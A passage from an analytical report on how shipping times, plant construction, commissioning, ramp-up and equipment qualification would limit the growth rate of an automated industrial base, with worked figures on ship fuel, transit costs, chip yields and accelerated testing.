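| Container ship, Shanghai to Los Angeles | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Container ship, Shanghai to New York through Panama | 26 | 40 | 66 |
| Container ship, Shanghai to Rotterdam round Africa | 34 | 24 | 58 |
| Ore ship, Western Australia to northern China | 12 | 5 to 8 | 17 to 20 |
| Train, China to Germany | 11 | 4 to 9 | 15 to 20 |
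| Truck, 1,000 km | Half a day | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Air freight, Shanghai to Los Angeles | Half a day | 3 to 6 | 4 to 7 |

The container totals exclude the trip from the port to the buyer, which adds perhaps two to five days. Containers can leave a port within a day; at Savannah, Georgia, they leave by rail about 20 hours after coming off the ship (Guthrie, *Return to Suez routing reduces India-Savannah transit 10-14 days*, 2026).

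Attacks on ships in the Red Sea led container lines to abandon the Suez Canal in December 2023 and sail round Africa. A voyage between Asia and Europe takes 26 to 28 days through the canal and 36 to 40 days round Africa, according to Reporter.gr's *Η επιστροφή στο Σουέζ αυξάνει την διαθέσιμη χωρητικότητα*. The canal route also saves 10 to 14 days between India and Savannah. Container lines began to return in July 2026, and by early October the canal carried just over half as much container capacity as in 2023 (MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026)). Hürriyet Daily News' *Hapag-Lloyd targets full Suez return in early 2027* reports that the German line Hapag-Lloyd expects to complete its return in the first quarter of 2027.

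A longer route also needs more ships. A weekly service that takes ten days longer in each direction needs about three more ships to keep its schedule. The shipowners' association BIMCO estimates that the detour raises demand for container ships by about 10%, according to MarineLink. An automated industrial base would have to build those ships, so the detour would lengthen its payback time as well as its lag.

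Queues added more delay in 2026. The average wait for a berth at Shanghai rose from 1.6 days in May to 3.9 in August, MundoMaritimo's *Congestión en Shanghái y otros puertos de Asia incide negativamente* reports. By October, congestion was tying up about 12% of the world's container ship capacity (Schuler (2026), *Port Congestion Ties Up 12% of Global Global Container Shipping Capacity*). Only 50.6% of container ships arrived on schedule in September, and the late ones were 6.65 days late on average, according to PortNews' *Global liner schedule reliability rises to 50.6% after three monthly falls*. Averaged over all ships, the delay was about 3.3 days.

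The trip from China to the American East Coast lengthened by 12.5 days in under six months, from 53.6 days in Flexport's February figures. Flexport told customers in June that ships on that route had little spare room and that the Panama Canal was about to limit how deep they could sit in the water. More cranes, berths and ships would remove most of these delays, but they would not reopen a closed route. During the war in the Gulf, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell from about 129 ships a day in February 2026 to single digits in early March (Schuler (2026), in *Hormuz Shockwaves*).

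### Power and speed

Water resistance on a hull rises roughly with the square of the ship's speed. Power is resistance multiplied by speed, so it rises roughly with the cube, as *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) explains in a study of a Canadian coastguard ship. A ship that goes twice as fast therefore burns about eight times as much fuel per day and four times as much per mile. The waves a ship makes increase its fuel use further as it approaches the speed of a wave as long as its hull, about 44 knots for a ship 330 metres long.

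A ship that carries 8,000 standard 20-foot containers burns about 150 tonnes of fuel a day at 21 knots and 225 at 24, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Fuel Consumption by Containership Size and Speed*. The 5,700-nautical-mile trip from Shanghai to Los Angeles takes 11.3 days and 1,700 tonnes of fuel at the lower speed, or 9.9 days and 2,230 tonnes at the higher, so the faster trip saves 34 hours and burns 530 more tonnes. Halving the 11.3 days would mean sailing at 42 knots and burning about 6,800 tonnes, not counting the extra resistance from waves.

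Sailing faster pays if it costs less than the delay it avoids. If fuel costs $600 a tonne, the faster crossing costs about $225,000 for each day saved. Interest at 6% a year on a $400 million cargo is only about $66,000 a day, which is one reason ships sail slowly now. In a base that doubles every year, a day's delay to the same cargo would cost about $760,000.

When a ship's daily fuel use rises with the cube of its speed, total cost is lowest at the speed where a day's fuel costs half as much as a day's delay. For this ship, in an industrial base that doubles yearly, that speed is about 34 knots, which would cut the crossing to seven days. In the 1970s the American line Sea-Land ran container ships at 33 knots, but it sold them after oil prices rose. With monthly doubling, the formula gives 78 knots, far beyond what such a hull could reach, so the ship's speed would be limited by physics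 instead of cost.

Ships that already sail slowly need less extra fuel to speed up than the cube rule implies. Adland, Cariou and Wolff (2020), in *Optimal ship speed and the cubic law revisited*, analysed fuel records from 16 oil tankers and found that the rule holds only near a ship's design speed. Measurements of a loaded tanker in *Towards Improved Prediction of Ship Performance* (2022) show power rising with speed to an exponent of 1.8 at low speeds and 2.8 at higher ones.

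According to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, a 63,000-tonne bulk carrier burns 155 kilograms of fuel per nautical mile at 12.5 knots and 180 at 15. On the 3,600 nautical miles from Western Australia to northern China, the higher speed saves two days and adds about $45,000 in fuel costs at $500 a tonne. For a cargo of 60,000 tonnes of ore at $100 a tonne, arriving two days sooner is worth about $23,000 if the industrial base doubles yearly and $280,000 if it doubles monthly. So unless ships were scarce, ore carriers would speed up only if growth were much faster than yearly doubling.

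### What a day in transit costs

*Time as a Trade Barrier* (2013), by the economists David Hummels and Georg Schaur, estimates how much traders will pay to save a day in transit. It combines shipping schedules with American import records from 1991 to 2005, which give the value, weight and freight cost of goods by product, country of origin and coast of entry. A voyage from Japan takes longer to New York than to Los Angeles, for example, so importers on the East Coast have more reason to fly the same goods. From how much more they flew and how much extra they paid to do so, Hummels and Schaur calculated that each day in transit was equivalent to a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1% of the goods' value. Parts and components were the most sensitive to delay.

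The estimate covers goods for which air and sea compete, so it is of little use for ore. A later study, *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier* (2019), used a different method and found that an extra day spent on border procedures was equivalent to a tariff of 0.82 percentage points, mostly because of the time needed to prepare documents.

Interest on the goods costs only about 0.02% a day, so most of what traders pay for speed must have other causes. Goods that arrive late miss sales, buyers have to guess weeks ahead what they will need, and one missing part can stop an assembly line. Fast growth would add a further cost, the factor exp(gL) from the growth equation. For goods that spend *t* days in transit in a base that doubles every *d* days, it equals 2^(t/d):

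| Days in transit | Doubling in a year | Doubling in 90 days | Doubling in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 14 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| 38 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 2.4 |
| 58 | 1.12 | 1.56 | 3.8 |

Yearly doubling adds 0.2% a day, which is less than Hummels and Schaur measured, but monthly doubling adds 2.3%, which is more than their highest figure. Monthly doubling would probably raise the existing costs of delay too, since a buyer ordering two months ahead would have to guess the needs of an industrial base four times as large.

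Shipping lines already accept risks to save time. MundoMaritimo's *Retorno de portacontenedores al Canal de Suez ofrece beneficios acotados* reports an estimate by the consultancy Drewry that a very large ship saves only about $1 million per round trip by using the Suez Canal, while war insurance at 0.3% of the ship's value would cost $1.35 million. Drewry concludes that the lines are returning to the canal mainly because shorter voyages let them use their ships more and deliver faster.

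Air freight is the other way to shorten shipping times. Suppose it costs $5 a kilogram from China to the United States, compared with $0.30 by sea, and saves 33 days. If the only cost of delay is interest at 8% a year, the extra $4.70 is justified only for goods worth at least $670 a kilogram. That threshold falls to about $73 if the industrial base doubles every year, $16 if it doubles every 90 days and $4 if it doubles every 30.

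AI servers cost $2,000 or more a kilogram and are worth flying even now. If the industrial base doubled every year, Binder's $30,000 humanoid robot would be worth flying too, at $500 a kilogram if it weighs 60 kilograms. Machine tools, at around $20 a kilogram, would go by air if the doubling time were 90 days, and copper, at $10, would if it were 30 days. Steel, at under $1, would still go by sea.

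These thresholds assume that air freight stays at $5, but the price would rise if everyone switched to it. Aircraft carry under 1% of world trade by weight, so the industrial base would have to build many more of them. A large cargo plane also burns about a kilogram of fuel for each kilogram it carries across the Pacific, roughly 50 times as much as the container ship at 21 knots.

### Three crossings for one robot

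Suppose a factory in Ohio buys a robot that was assembled in Germany, with motors made in China from Chilean copper. Using the times above and round figures for the other legs, the copper's journey is:

| Leg | Days moving | Days waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean mine to port | 1 | 5 |
| Chile to China by ore ship | 33 | 5 |
| Smelter to wire mill to motor factory in China | 3 | 3 |
| China to Rotterdam by container | 34 | 24 |
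| Rotterdam to the robot factory | 1 | 2 |
| Germany to New York by container | 9 | 18 |
| New York to Ohio | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 82 | 60 |

The copper spends 142 days between factories, not counting time inside them. This delay makes the copper 31% more expensive if the base doubles every year, and 27 times as expensive if it doubles every 30 days.

Only the copper makes all three crossings, though. The value added in China spends 92 days in transit, and the value added in Germany spends 31. If the metals account for 10% of the robot's cost, the Chinese parts for 40% and German assembly for 50%, transit raises the total cost by 14% with yearly doubling and multiplies it by about seven with 30-day doubling. A dispersed supply chain therefore adds modestly to costs for a base that doubles every year but is unworkable for one that doubles every month.

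### Putting the chain on one site

Building the whole supply chain in one place would reduce shipping time. The first obstacle is that few places have iron, copper, bauxite and the other minerals it needs close together. Miners have to concentrate copper ore near the mine, but they can ship the concentrate anywhere.

Power is less of an obstacle. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 800 megawatts continuously. Supplying it with solar power would take about 64 square kilometres of panels, plus storage for the night. The panels can be outside the industrial site because electricity arrives almost instantly, though the power lines require metal.

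Some plants also produce more than a single site can use. A small site could not keep a continuous annealing line busy, so it would have to use coil furnaces or buy its sheet steel elsewhere. Chip plants have the same problem, but chips are light and valuable enough to ship by air. If a site's area grows a hundredfold, distances within it grow tenfold, so at some point building a second site makes more sense.

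Chinese industrial clusters already keep parts of their supply chains close together. Carmakers around Shanghai can buy batteries from Changzhou and castings from Ningbo, and trucks can deliver both the same day. If a chain has 20 links and each takes half a day including loading, goods spend a total of ten days between steps. That adds 2% to the cost of the earliest inputs if the industrial base doubles every year, and 26% if it doubles every 30 days. But the clusters still import most of their iron ore and copper concentrate, and ore from Brazil spends about 37 days at sea.

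The sailing times of those imports matter little, because ore is cheap compared with what factories make from it. A tonne of steel takes about $160 worth of iron ore, and a tonne of machine tools might be worth $20,000. Even if the industrial base doubled every 30 days, 20 days in transit from Australia would add only about half a percent to the cost of the machine tools, or 1% if the steel took another month to become a machine. A fast-growing base could therefore import ore by sea and chips by air, and keep the production steps in between close together.

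On a site ten kilometres across, a vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour takes half an hour to cross, and loading and unloading might take as long again. Twenty links would then take about 20 hours. Binder, who tests how a fixed delay at every link affects growth, expects most such delays to fall below a day when factories are located together. Smaller loads reduce waiting, because a plant that makes 100 tonnes a day needs almost five hours to fill a 20-tonne truck, whereas a conveyor can move output as it is made. A co-located chain needs at least about one day of transit after the ore arrives. Unless the site has its own mines, bringing in the ore adds 17 to 20 days from Australia, or about six weeks for copper concentrate from Chile.

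## Building, starting and ramping up plants

Once its materials are on site, a new plant goes through construction, commissioning (testing, heating and starting the plant) and ramp-up (raising output to nameplate capacity) before it adds fully to the industrial base. The fastest builders have put up large factories in about six months. Commissioning takes from days to a few months. Ramp-up time varies most, since copies of working plants have reached capacity within a year while some first-of-a-kind plants never have.

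### Record and typical construction times

Most factories take one to two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Fast projects usually started with something that others have to build or arrange first:

| Plant | Usual time | Fast case | What was already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car factory | One to two years | 168 days (Tesla, Shanghai) | A car and production methods proven in California, and officials who approved work in stages |
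| AI data centre | One and a half to two years | 122 days (xAI, Memphis) | The empty shell of an appliance factory |
| Chip factory | About 38 months in the United States | About 19 months in Taiwan | Contractors who build one chip factory after another |
| Iron ore pellet plant | Two to three years | 16 months (Lloyds Metals, India) | A first pellet plant on the same site |

The chip figures are estimates by Exyte, which builds chip factories. xAI published its own time. The pellet plant figure comes from the Free Press Journal's *Lloyds Metals commissions 4 MTPA pellet plant at Konsari*. The other usual times are round figures.

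Record build times often leave out part of the process. Tesla broke ground in Shanghai in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December, so an automated industrial base would have waited almost a year for output. xAI's 122 days in Memphis exclude constructing the building. They also exclude a full grid connection, because xAI powered the site with gas turbines on trailers.

Fast builders overlap as much work as they can. They order slow-to-make machines before breaking ground, keep crews on site around the clock, put up several sections of the frame at once, and install equipment at one end of the building while roofers are still working on the other. They also move work off site. A workshop can assemble pumps, pipes and wiring on a steel frame while the foundations harden, much as American shipyards prefabricated sections of Liberty ships during the Second World War. With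 this overlap, curing the concrete delays the schedule by only a few days.

Ordinary projects run late. Gas processing plants take nearly 30% longer on average than scheduled when companies approve them, according to *Gas Plant Cost, Schedule Targeting Trails Industry Average* by IPA, a consultancy that tracks industrial projects. At that rate, a plant scheduled for 20 months would take about 26. Even Tesla needed about two years for its factory near Berlin.

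*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working day and night could finish structures in three to six months. Human crews have already come close to that speed on prepared sites, so the estimate seems reasonable for a car factory, which is mostly a large shed full of machines made elsewhere. It is more doubtful for a chip factory, where crews must finish and clean the air system before most of the machines can go in.

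### Heating a furnace for the first time

*Commissioning* sets out the plan for an Australian gold plant, which follows the usual order of work. Crews check the wiring and motors, run the machines empty, circulate water and then feed in stockpiled ore, slowly at first. The checks start in mid-2027 and the first ore follows late that year. Crews will probably spend most of those months finding and fixing faults, which more workers and better tests could speed up.

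Plants that run hot also have to warm up slowly. Brick and refractory concrete, the heat-resistant materials that line furnaces, hold water when new. If the lining heats too quickly, the water turns to steam faster than it can escape. The trapped steam reaches a pressure of about 1.6 megapascals at 200 °C and about 4 megapascals at 250 °C. New refractory concrete may fail under a pull of only a few megapascals, so the lining can burst.

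Uneven expansion also cracks linings. When the inner face of a lining warms at a steady rate r, it runs hotter than the outer face by about:

ΔT ≈ r·d²/(2α)

where d is the thickness and α is the thermal diffusivity from the earlier rule for heating time. With an α of 10⁻⁶ m²/s, a lining 30 centimetres thick can warm by only 8 °C an hour if the difference must stay below 100 °C. Reaching 1,200 °C then takes six days. A lining half as thick could do it in a day and a half.

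Real schedules depend on the brick as well as its thickness. These are round figures for ordinary practice:

| Plant | Drying and heating | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | One to two weeks for the furnace, and a month or more for air heaters lined with silica brick | First iron about a day after lighting, full output weeks later |
| Coke ovens | Eight to 12 weeks | First coke about a day after loading the coal |
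| Glass furnace | One to two weeks | Several days to fill it with molten glass |
| Aluminium cell | Two to four days | A month or more before the bath and lining settle |

Coke ovens take so long to heat up because their silica brick walls expand by a little over 1%. Most of this expansion happens below 300 °C, when crystals in the brick change form. The wall of a 16-metre oven grows almost 20 centimetres longer, and the crew has to keep dozens of walls expanding together while adjusting the steel frame that holds them.

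In a base that doubled every month, the resources already put into the ovens could have grown fivefold elsewhere during ten weeks of heating. With yearly doubling, they could have grown 14%. A fast-growing base would therefore avoid coke ovens and make iron with hydrogen or electricity. Other furnaces could use thinner linings, pre-fired bricks, or ceramic fibre, which holds little water and can heat up in hours. Makers also mix plastic fibres into refractory concrete, and these melt and leave channels for the steam.

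Binder allows one to two weeks to heat up the hottest plants in his solar design, which include aluminium cells and porcelain kilns. This agrees with the table. He leaves out the month or so an aluminium cell takes to settle, but that matters little because the cell makes metal during that time. A smelter can also start its cells a few at a time, and each one produces as soon as it is hot.

### Conditioning catalysts and testing for leaks

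Chemical plants often receive their catalysts in an inactive form. Ammonia plants react nitrogen with hydrogen over an iron catalyst, which usually arrives as magnetite, an iron oxide. Operators pass hot hydrogen through the reactor to remove the oxygen, which leaves as water. A 100-tonne charge gives off about 30 tonnes of water, and too much vapour at once damages the iron that has already formed. Operators therefore raise the temperature slowly, over roughly four to ten days.

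The supplier can do most of the catalyst reduction before delivery. Catalyst that arrives already reduced, with a thin protective skin of oxide, needs only a day or two in the reactor. It costs more, but in a fast-growing industrial base, most of the reduction would occupy the supplier's small furnace instead of the whole ammonia plant.

Before a plant can start, crews have to show that it does not leak. They fill pipes and vessels with water and raise the pressure, usually to between 1.3 and 1.5 times what the equipment must withstand in service. Then they drain and dry the system, search for small leaks with gas, and flush out the air with nitrogen to prevent explosions. Each test lasts minutes to hours, but a large plant has hundreds of sections, and drying can take days. Different crews can test different sections at the same time, and workshops can test assembled units before shipping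 them, so that only the joints made on site still need testing.

### How quickly new plants reach their design output

In 1998 the metallurgist Terry McNulty collected the histories of 41 metallurgical and chemical plants and plotted their output as a share of design capacity against time since commissioning. He sorted them into four typical curves, which mining companies and their lenders still use to judge projects. *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025), by Hatch, an engineering firm that works with McNulty, lists what the plants in each group had in common. The output figures below are approximate readings of his curves.

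| Curve | Output after three years | Common features |
|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | Full design capacity, mostly within one to two years | Mature technology, detailed pilot tests, experienced staff |
| Series 2 | About 85% | Prototype equipment, incomplete pilot tests, or very hot or corrosive conditions |
| Series 3 | About 70% | Also poorly understood feed, serious design flaws, or rushed engineering and construction |
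| Series 4 | Under about 50% | Also process chemistry that nobody understood, and prototypes in two or more critical steps |

McNulty has since extended the collection to about 140 plants. Roughly half followed Series 1, and the best plants did better than that. According to Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026), a quarter of ramp-ups still fail after more than 25 years of better tools and models. *The Impact of Commissioning and Start-Up Performance on a Mining/Metallurgical Project* (Mackey and Nesset, 2003) also reports that start-up time correlates with how new and uncertain a design is.

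These are case histories rather than a random sample, and inadequate pilot tests are easier to spot after a plant has failed. Hatch also earns money from the careful preparation it recommends. Still, the list links rushed engineering and construction to slow ramp-up, so extrapolating from construction records could mislead. A company that saves six months of building and then runs at 70% of capacity for three years loses output overall.

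Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, had already measured the effect of new technology. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, analysed confidential data on 44 plants from 34 oil, chemical and mineral companies. They fitted an equation for a plant's output in months seven to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of its design:

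output = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

N is the number of process steps that are new to commercial use. B is the percentage of the heat and material calculations that use data from earlier plants. W is the difficulty of handling waste, rated from 0 to 5. S is 1 if the plant processes solids and 0 if it does not.

For a plant that handles solids and has two new steps, half of its calculations based on earlier plants and a waste rating of 2, the equation predicts 57% of design output. If a company built the same plant again, N would be 0 and B would be 100, and the prediction would rise to 93%. The equation describes plants of the 1960s and 1970s, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap.

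Solids are hard to process because powders and lumps clog, stick, wear out equipment and behave differently in large vessels than in small ones. Merrow later surveyed around 40 American and Canadian plants that process solids. About two-thirds produced less than 80% of their design output, and about a quarter produced less than 40%. Most of an industrial base's heavy plants, from ore mills to cement works, handle solids.

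IPA's *Closing the Operational Performance Gap* finds that business decisions affect early operation significantly more than technical or design faults do. One such decision is staffing, because a plant often needs about three times as many operators and maintenance workers during start-up as it does later. Companies tend to notice this too late. An automated industrial base could send extra robots for start-up and move them elsewhere once the plant runs smoothly.

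### Pioneers and copies

Nickel plants in Indonesia show how much time copying an earlier plant can save. They use high-pressure acid leaching, which dissolves nickel from ore with hot sulphuric acid in large steel pressure vessels. Western companies built several such plants and struggled to run them. At Goro in New Caledonia, ramp-up took two years longer than planned and the plant hardly reached its capacity, S&P Global reports. Western plants took an average of five or more years to reach capacity, while the new Indonesian ones took under 12 months, according to Wood Mackenzie's *The rise and rise of Indonesian HPAL*.

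The Ramu plant in Papua New Guinea took six years to reach capacity. One of the Indonesian plants that copied it, on Obi Island, took 12 months with a very similar process and the same engineers. Chinese companies built both Ramu and the Indonesian plants, so repeating a design that already worked probably explains much of the difference. The Indonesian plants also had the advantage of standing next to existing nickel smelters with workers, roads and ore supplies.

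Later projects suggest that the gain has lasted. S&P Global reports that one owner expected a new Indonesian plant, which started up in 2026, to reach 72,000 tonnes a year by October. Builders of an even larger plant installed its first pressure vessel in December 2025, three months after work began, and expected production in early 2026 (Project Blue's *PT KNI delivers first autoclave at Indonesian HPAL project* (2025)). Those three months probably leave out site preparation, and the October and early 2026 dates are the companies' own forecasts.

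A copy of an existing plant avoids design errors, wrongly sized equipment and much of the operators' learning, but it still has to dry its linings, condition its catalysts and fill its tanks. If a plant recycles liquid and replaces 5% of it each day, impurities take about 60 days to climb to 95% of their final level, so an operator may see no trouble for weeks. Engineers at the first plant have to design a fix when the trouble appears, and copies include that fix from the start. The liquid in a copy still takes just as long to reach a steady composition.

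Slow ramp-up can greatly lengthen the doubling time. Suppose a base would double every year if its plants had a three-month lag and ran at full output from their first day. If their output instead climbed evenly over 12 months, the doubling time would be about 15 months. If it climbed over five years, as at the Western nickel plants, the base would take about two years to double. Engineers cannot always avoid a slow ramp-up by copying existing plants. Verbaan notes in *Industry Track Record in Ramping-up Critical Mineral Projects* that plants for rare earths, lithium or gallium have few predecessors, and may need pilot or demonstration plants first.

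### Yield in a new chip factory

A new chip factory can run its machines at full speed and still sell little, because most of its chips are faulty. In the simplest model, faults land at random, and the yield, or share of good chips, is:

Y = exp(−A·D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With one defect per square centimetre, 37% of one-centimetre-square chips work. With 0.1, the yield is 90%. Large chips suffer far more. An AI chip of eight square centimetres would have a yield of 45% at the lower defect density and almost zero at the higher one, although makers rescue many faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.

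Engineers lower D by finding what causes the defects, changing something and checking the next wafers, which is slow when production takes four months. If each round took a full production cycle and halved the defects, a tenfold reduction would take 3.3 rounds, or 13 months with a 120-day cycle and five and a half with a 50-day cycle. Factories get faster answers by sending wafers through only a few steps and by inspecting wafers partway through production, but some faults show up only in finished chips.

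*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a forum post by someone who works in the field, suggests that advanced AI could do the engineers' share of this work 100 to 1,000 times faster. Wafers would then wait for machines and technicians rather than for engineers' decisions. The post treats human technicians as a lasting constraint. Robots would remove that constraint, but neither robots nor AI would shorten the time it takes to process a wafer through 80 masks.

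Copying an existing factory also helps with ramp-up. In the 1990s Intel adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which it reproduced every detail of its development factory at new sites, down to the equipment settings. New factories then started at about the same yield as the original, without repeating the work of raising it. In 2024 a TSMC executive said that early yields at its Arizona factory were about four percentage points above those of similar plants in Taiwan. So most of the work of raising yields comes with a new generation of chips, and an industrial base that kept building the same generation would need to do it only once.

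### Opening a plant in stages

The half-time rule estimates the lag as half the construction time, which gives six months for a 12-month project. But it assumes that production starts only when the whole project is finished, and most factories can open in parts.

Suppose 40% of the money goes into shared works, such as the ground, the roof and the power supply, which take the first 4.8 months. Crews then install six production lines one after another, each taking 10% of the money and 1.2 months, and each line starts as soon as it is ready. Money for a line is spent an average of 0.6 months before that line starts. For the shared works the average lag is 6.6 months, because the money is spent 2.4 months into the project on average and the lines start at nine months on average. The average lag over all the spending is three months, half of what the rule gives, although the last line starts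 on the same day as before.

A ramp-up in which output climbs evenly over six months adds about three months to the lag, which would cancel the whole gain from opening in stages. But staged opening can also reduce the ramp-up delay, because crews fix faults on the first line and build the corrections into the other five.

### Units small enough to finish in a factory

A plant made of many small units can open in small stages, and workers can assemble and test each unit in a factory before shipping it, as they already do with solar panels and battery cabinets. The head of a critical minerals company told Fastmarkets that her company had proved it could deploy a unit in under 12 months, with many more in parallel, though she conceded that a single unit doesn't produce much.

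The disadvantage of small plants is that they cost more per unit of capacity. Engineers often estimate that the cost of a process plant is proportional to its capacity to the power of 0.6, because a vessel's volume grows faster than the area of its walls. By that rule, ten plants with a tenth of the capacity each cost 2.5 times as much in total as one large plant. To justify the extra cost, the small plants would have to shorten the lag by 1.3 doubling times, which is 16 months if the industrial base doubles yearly and 40 days if it doubles monthly.

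Mass production narrows the cost gap between small units and a large plant. If the cost of a unit fell by 20% with each doubling of the number made, making ten times as many would halve it, and the small units would cost only about 1.2 times as much as the large plant. They would then be worth the extra cost if they saved about three months in an industrial base that doubles yearly, or eight days in one that doubles monthly.

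## Testing redesigned equipment before use

A builder who copies a proven machine has evidence that it lasts, because earlier copies have run for years. A redesign has no such record. Most ways around a slow step are redesigns, such as a faster cement, a thinner panel or a battery made from different metals. Users will rely on a new design only after qualification, the tests that show whether it survives heat, damp, load and time. Qualification therefore limits how fast designs improve but has little effect on how fast the industrial base can copy existing ones.

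### Copies and redesigns

Copies do need some tests, such as those on each large transformer, but these check the workmanship of one unit rather than the design. Chips come closer to an exception, because a copied chip factory has to test its own chips. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009), a standard from the chip makers' trade body, requires test samples from the same site and process as the finished product. The factory can run these tests while it is still raising its yield, which usually takes longer, so they add little to the lag.

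While a redesign is being tested, the base can keep copying the old design. If the base doubles every year and the redesign would let it double every six months, a year of testing means it doubles once that year instead of twice, and from then on it reaches every size six months late. The delay recurs when one redesign depends on the results of another, so four such redesigns, each tested for a year, would take four years.

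### How long the tests take

The table gives the longest test that each product normally has to pass. The times for pipes and alloys are ordinary practice.

| Product | Main test | Length | Service life in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Running at 125 °C or more for 1,000 hours | Six weeks | About ten years |
| Solar panel | 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity, and 200 cycles between −40 °C and 85 °C | About two months, with both tests at once | 25 to 30 years |
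| High-voltage cable | Raised voltage, with at least 180 cycles of heating and cooling | One year | About 40 years |
| Plastic pressure pipe | Steady pressure at several temperatures, for up to 9,000 hours | About a year | 50 years |
| Alloy for hot, loaded parts | Steady load at high temperature, for a third of the design life | 3.8 years | 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years |

JEDEC issued the current edition of its chip standard in August 2025. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, sets the solar and cable tests. IEC (2021) also requires makers to retest a solar panel after they change its design. The newest edition of the cable standard is IEC (2022). Each heating cycle for a cable takes at least 24 hours, 16 of them for cooling, so 180 cycles would fit into six months. The test lasts a full year to keep the insulation under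 voltage for that long.

None of these tests lasts as long as the period of use it represents. Within reasonable limits of cost and time, the solar tests show that a panel can withstand long exposure outdoors, but they do not predict its lifetime (IEC, 2021).

### From test hours to service years

Testers shorten the wait by making conditions harsher than in service. If a chip wears out through a chemical reaction or through the movement of atoms, the Arrhenius equation gives the speed-up from heat:

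acceleration = exp[(E/R)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

JEDEC gives the example of a chip that runs at 55 °C (328 kelvin) in service and at 125 °C (398 kelvin) in the test. The activation energy E is 0.7 electronvolts per atom, or about 67.5 kilojoules per mole, so E/R is about 8,120 kelvin. Multiplying this by the difference between 1/328 and 1/398, which is 0.000536, gives an exponent of about 4.36. The chip therefore wears about 78 times as fast in the test, and 1,000 hours of testing represent about nine years of continuous use.

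The service time that the test represents depends heavily on E. At 0.5 electronvolts the acceleration factor is only 22, and the same 1,000 hours represent 2.6 years. To measure E, engineers have to run parts at several temperatures until some fail, which for a new material can take longer than the qualification test.

Humidity tests can be shortened too. Under JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)*, 96 hours at 130 °C and 85% humidity count as at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C and the same humidity. This holds only for parts that absorb all the moisture they can within 24 hours, and thicker parts take longer.

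Testing more parts finds rarer faults but does not shorten the test. JEDEC asks for 231 chips from three production batches, and none may fail. Passing gives 90% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the chips have a fault the test would reveal. Testing 23,000 chips with no failures would lower that limit to about 0.01%, but it would still take 1,000 hours.

### Failures that the tests missed

A heated test is accurate only if the heat speeds up the failure that would happen in service. JEDEC warns that storing chips at too high a temperature can open voids where two metals meet. These voids would not form in normal use, so the test can reject a good chip. Above 180 °C, the heat can also suppress stress migration, in which metal slowly drifts along a chip's wiring under mechanical stress, so the test can pass a bad chip.

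Several stresses acting together can cause damage that none of them causes alone. Around 2010 some makers of solar panels began using back covers made of polyamide, a plastic related to nylon. The panels passed the IEC tests, but many of the covers cracked after about five years outdoors and let in moisture. The tests had applied ultraviolet light, damp and temperature swings one after another or to separate panels. Researchers at the American National Renewable Energy Laboratory later reproduced the cracks by combining light, heat, moisture and mechanical load in one chamber.

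A solar cell's lifetime depends on how it is operated as well as on the weather. In trials in Spain and Poland, perovskite cells aged faster when disconnected than when delivering power, according to pv magazine's *Outdoor testing identifies factors contributing to perovskite solar cell degradation* (2025). A laboratory that leaves its samples disconnected would therefore measure a different lifetime from one that draws current from them.

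Short tests can miss failures that take years to develop, as happened with plastic gas pipe. In the 1960s and 1970s American pipe makers tested polyethylene pipes under pressure for up to about 10,000 hours and extrapolated the results to 100,000 hours. In the tests the pipes mostly stretched until they burst. At lower stress, over many years, small cracks can grow through the wall without any stretching, and the pipe fails much sooner than the extrapolation predicts. In 1994 gas from a cracked pipe exploded in Waterloo, Iowa, and killed six people. In 1998 federal investigators concluded that the rating method may have overstated the strength of much of the gas pipe made up to the early 1980s.

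### Extrapolating creep

Metal under a steady load stretches slowly when it is hot, and eventually breaks. This is creep, and it limits the life of turbine blades and of steam pipes in power stations. Engineers often compare tests at different temperatures with the Larson–Miller parameter:

P = T·(20 + log₁₀ t)

where T is the absolute temperature and t is the time to break, in hours. At a given stress, tests with the same P should be equivalent. A part that must last 100,000 hours at 600 °C has a P of 873 × 25, or 21,825. At 650 °C the equivalent time is 4,400 hours, or six months, and at 700 °C it is 270 hours, or 11 days.

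The formula works as long as the metal keeps the same internal structure. Some steels with about 12% chromium get their strength from very fine nitride particles. After tens of thousands of hours at service temperature, coarse particles grow and use up the fine ones, and the steel weakens faster than short tests suggest. Longer tests of a related steel, P92, also lowered the estimate of the stress it can carry for 100,000 hours at 600 °C, from about 130 megapascals to 113.

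European guidelines therefore limit extrapolation to about three times the length of the longest test, which gives the 3.8 years in the table. A part that had to last only one year would need about four months of testing.

### A solar panel with one year to last

Binder's power system, which he estimates could double in weeks, relies on this kind of saving. Its one-year perovskite panels are sheets of plastic film that machines unroll on the ground. A square metre weighs about 100 grams.

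The strongest outdoor evidence comes from heavier panels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Report on the relevance of perovskite module outdoor ageing performance*, monitored 20 small panels in eastern China for three years and found that efficiency fell by only 2.83%. Several of the researchers work for Microquanta, which made the panels. Each panel had a single perovskite layer sealed between two sheets of tempered glass, each 3.2 millimetres thick. The glass alone weighs 16 kilograms per square metre, 160 times as much per square metre as Binder's whole panel.

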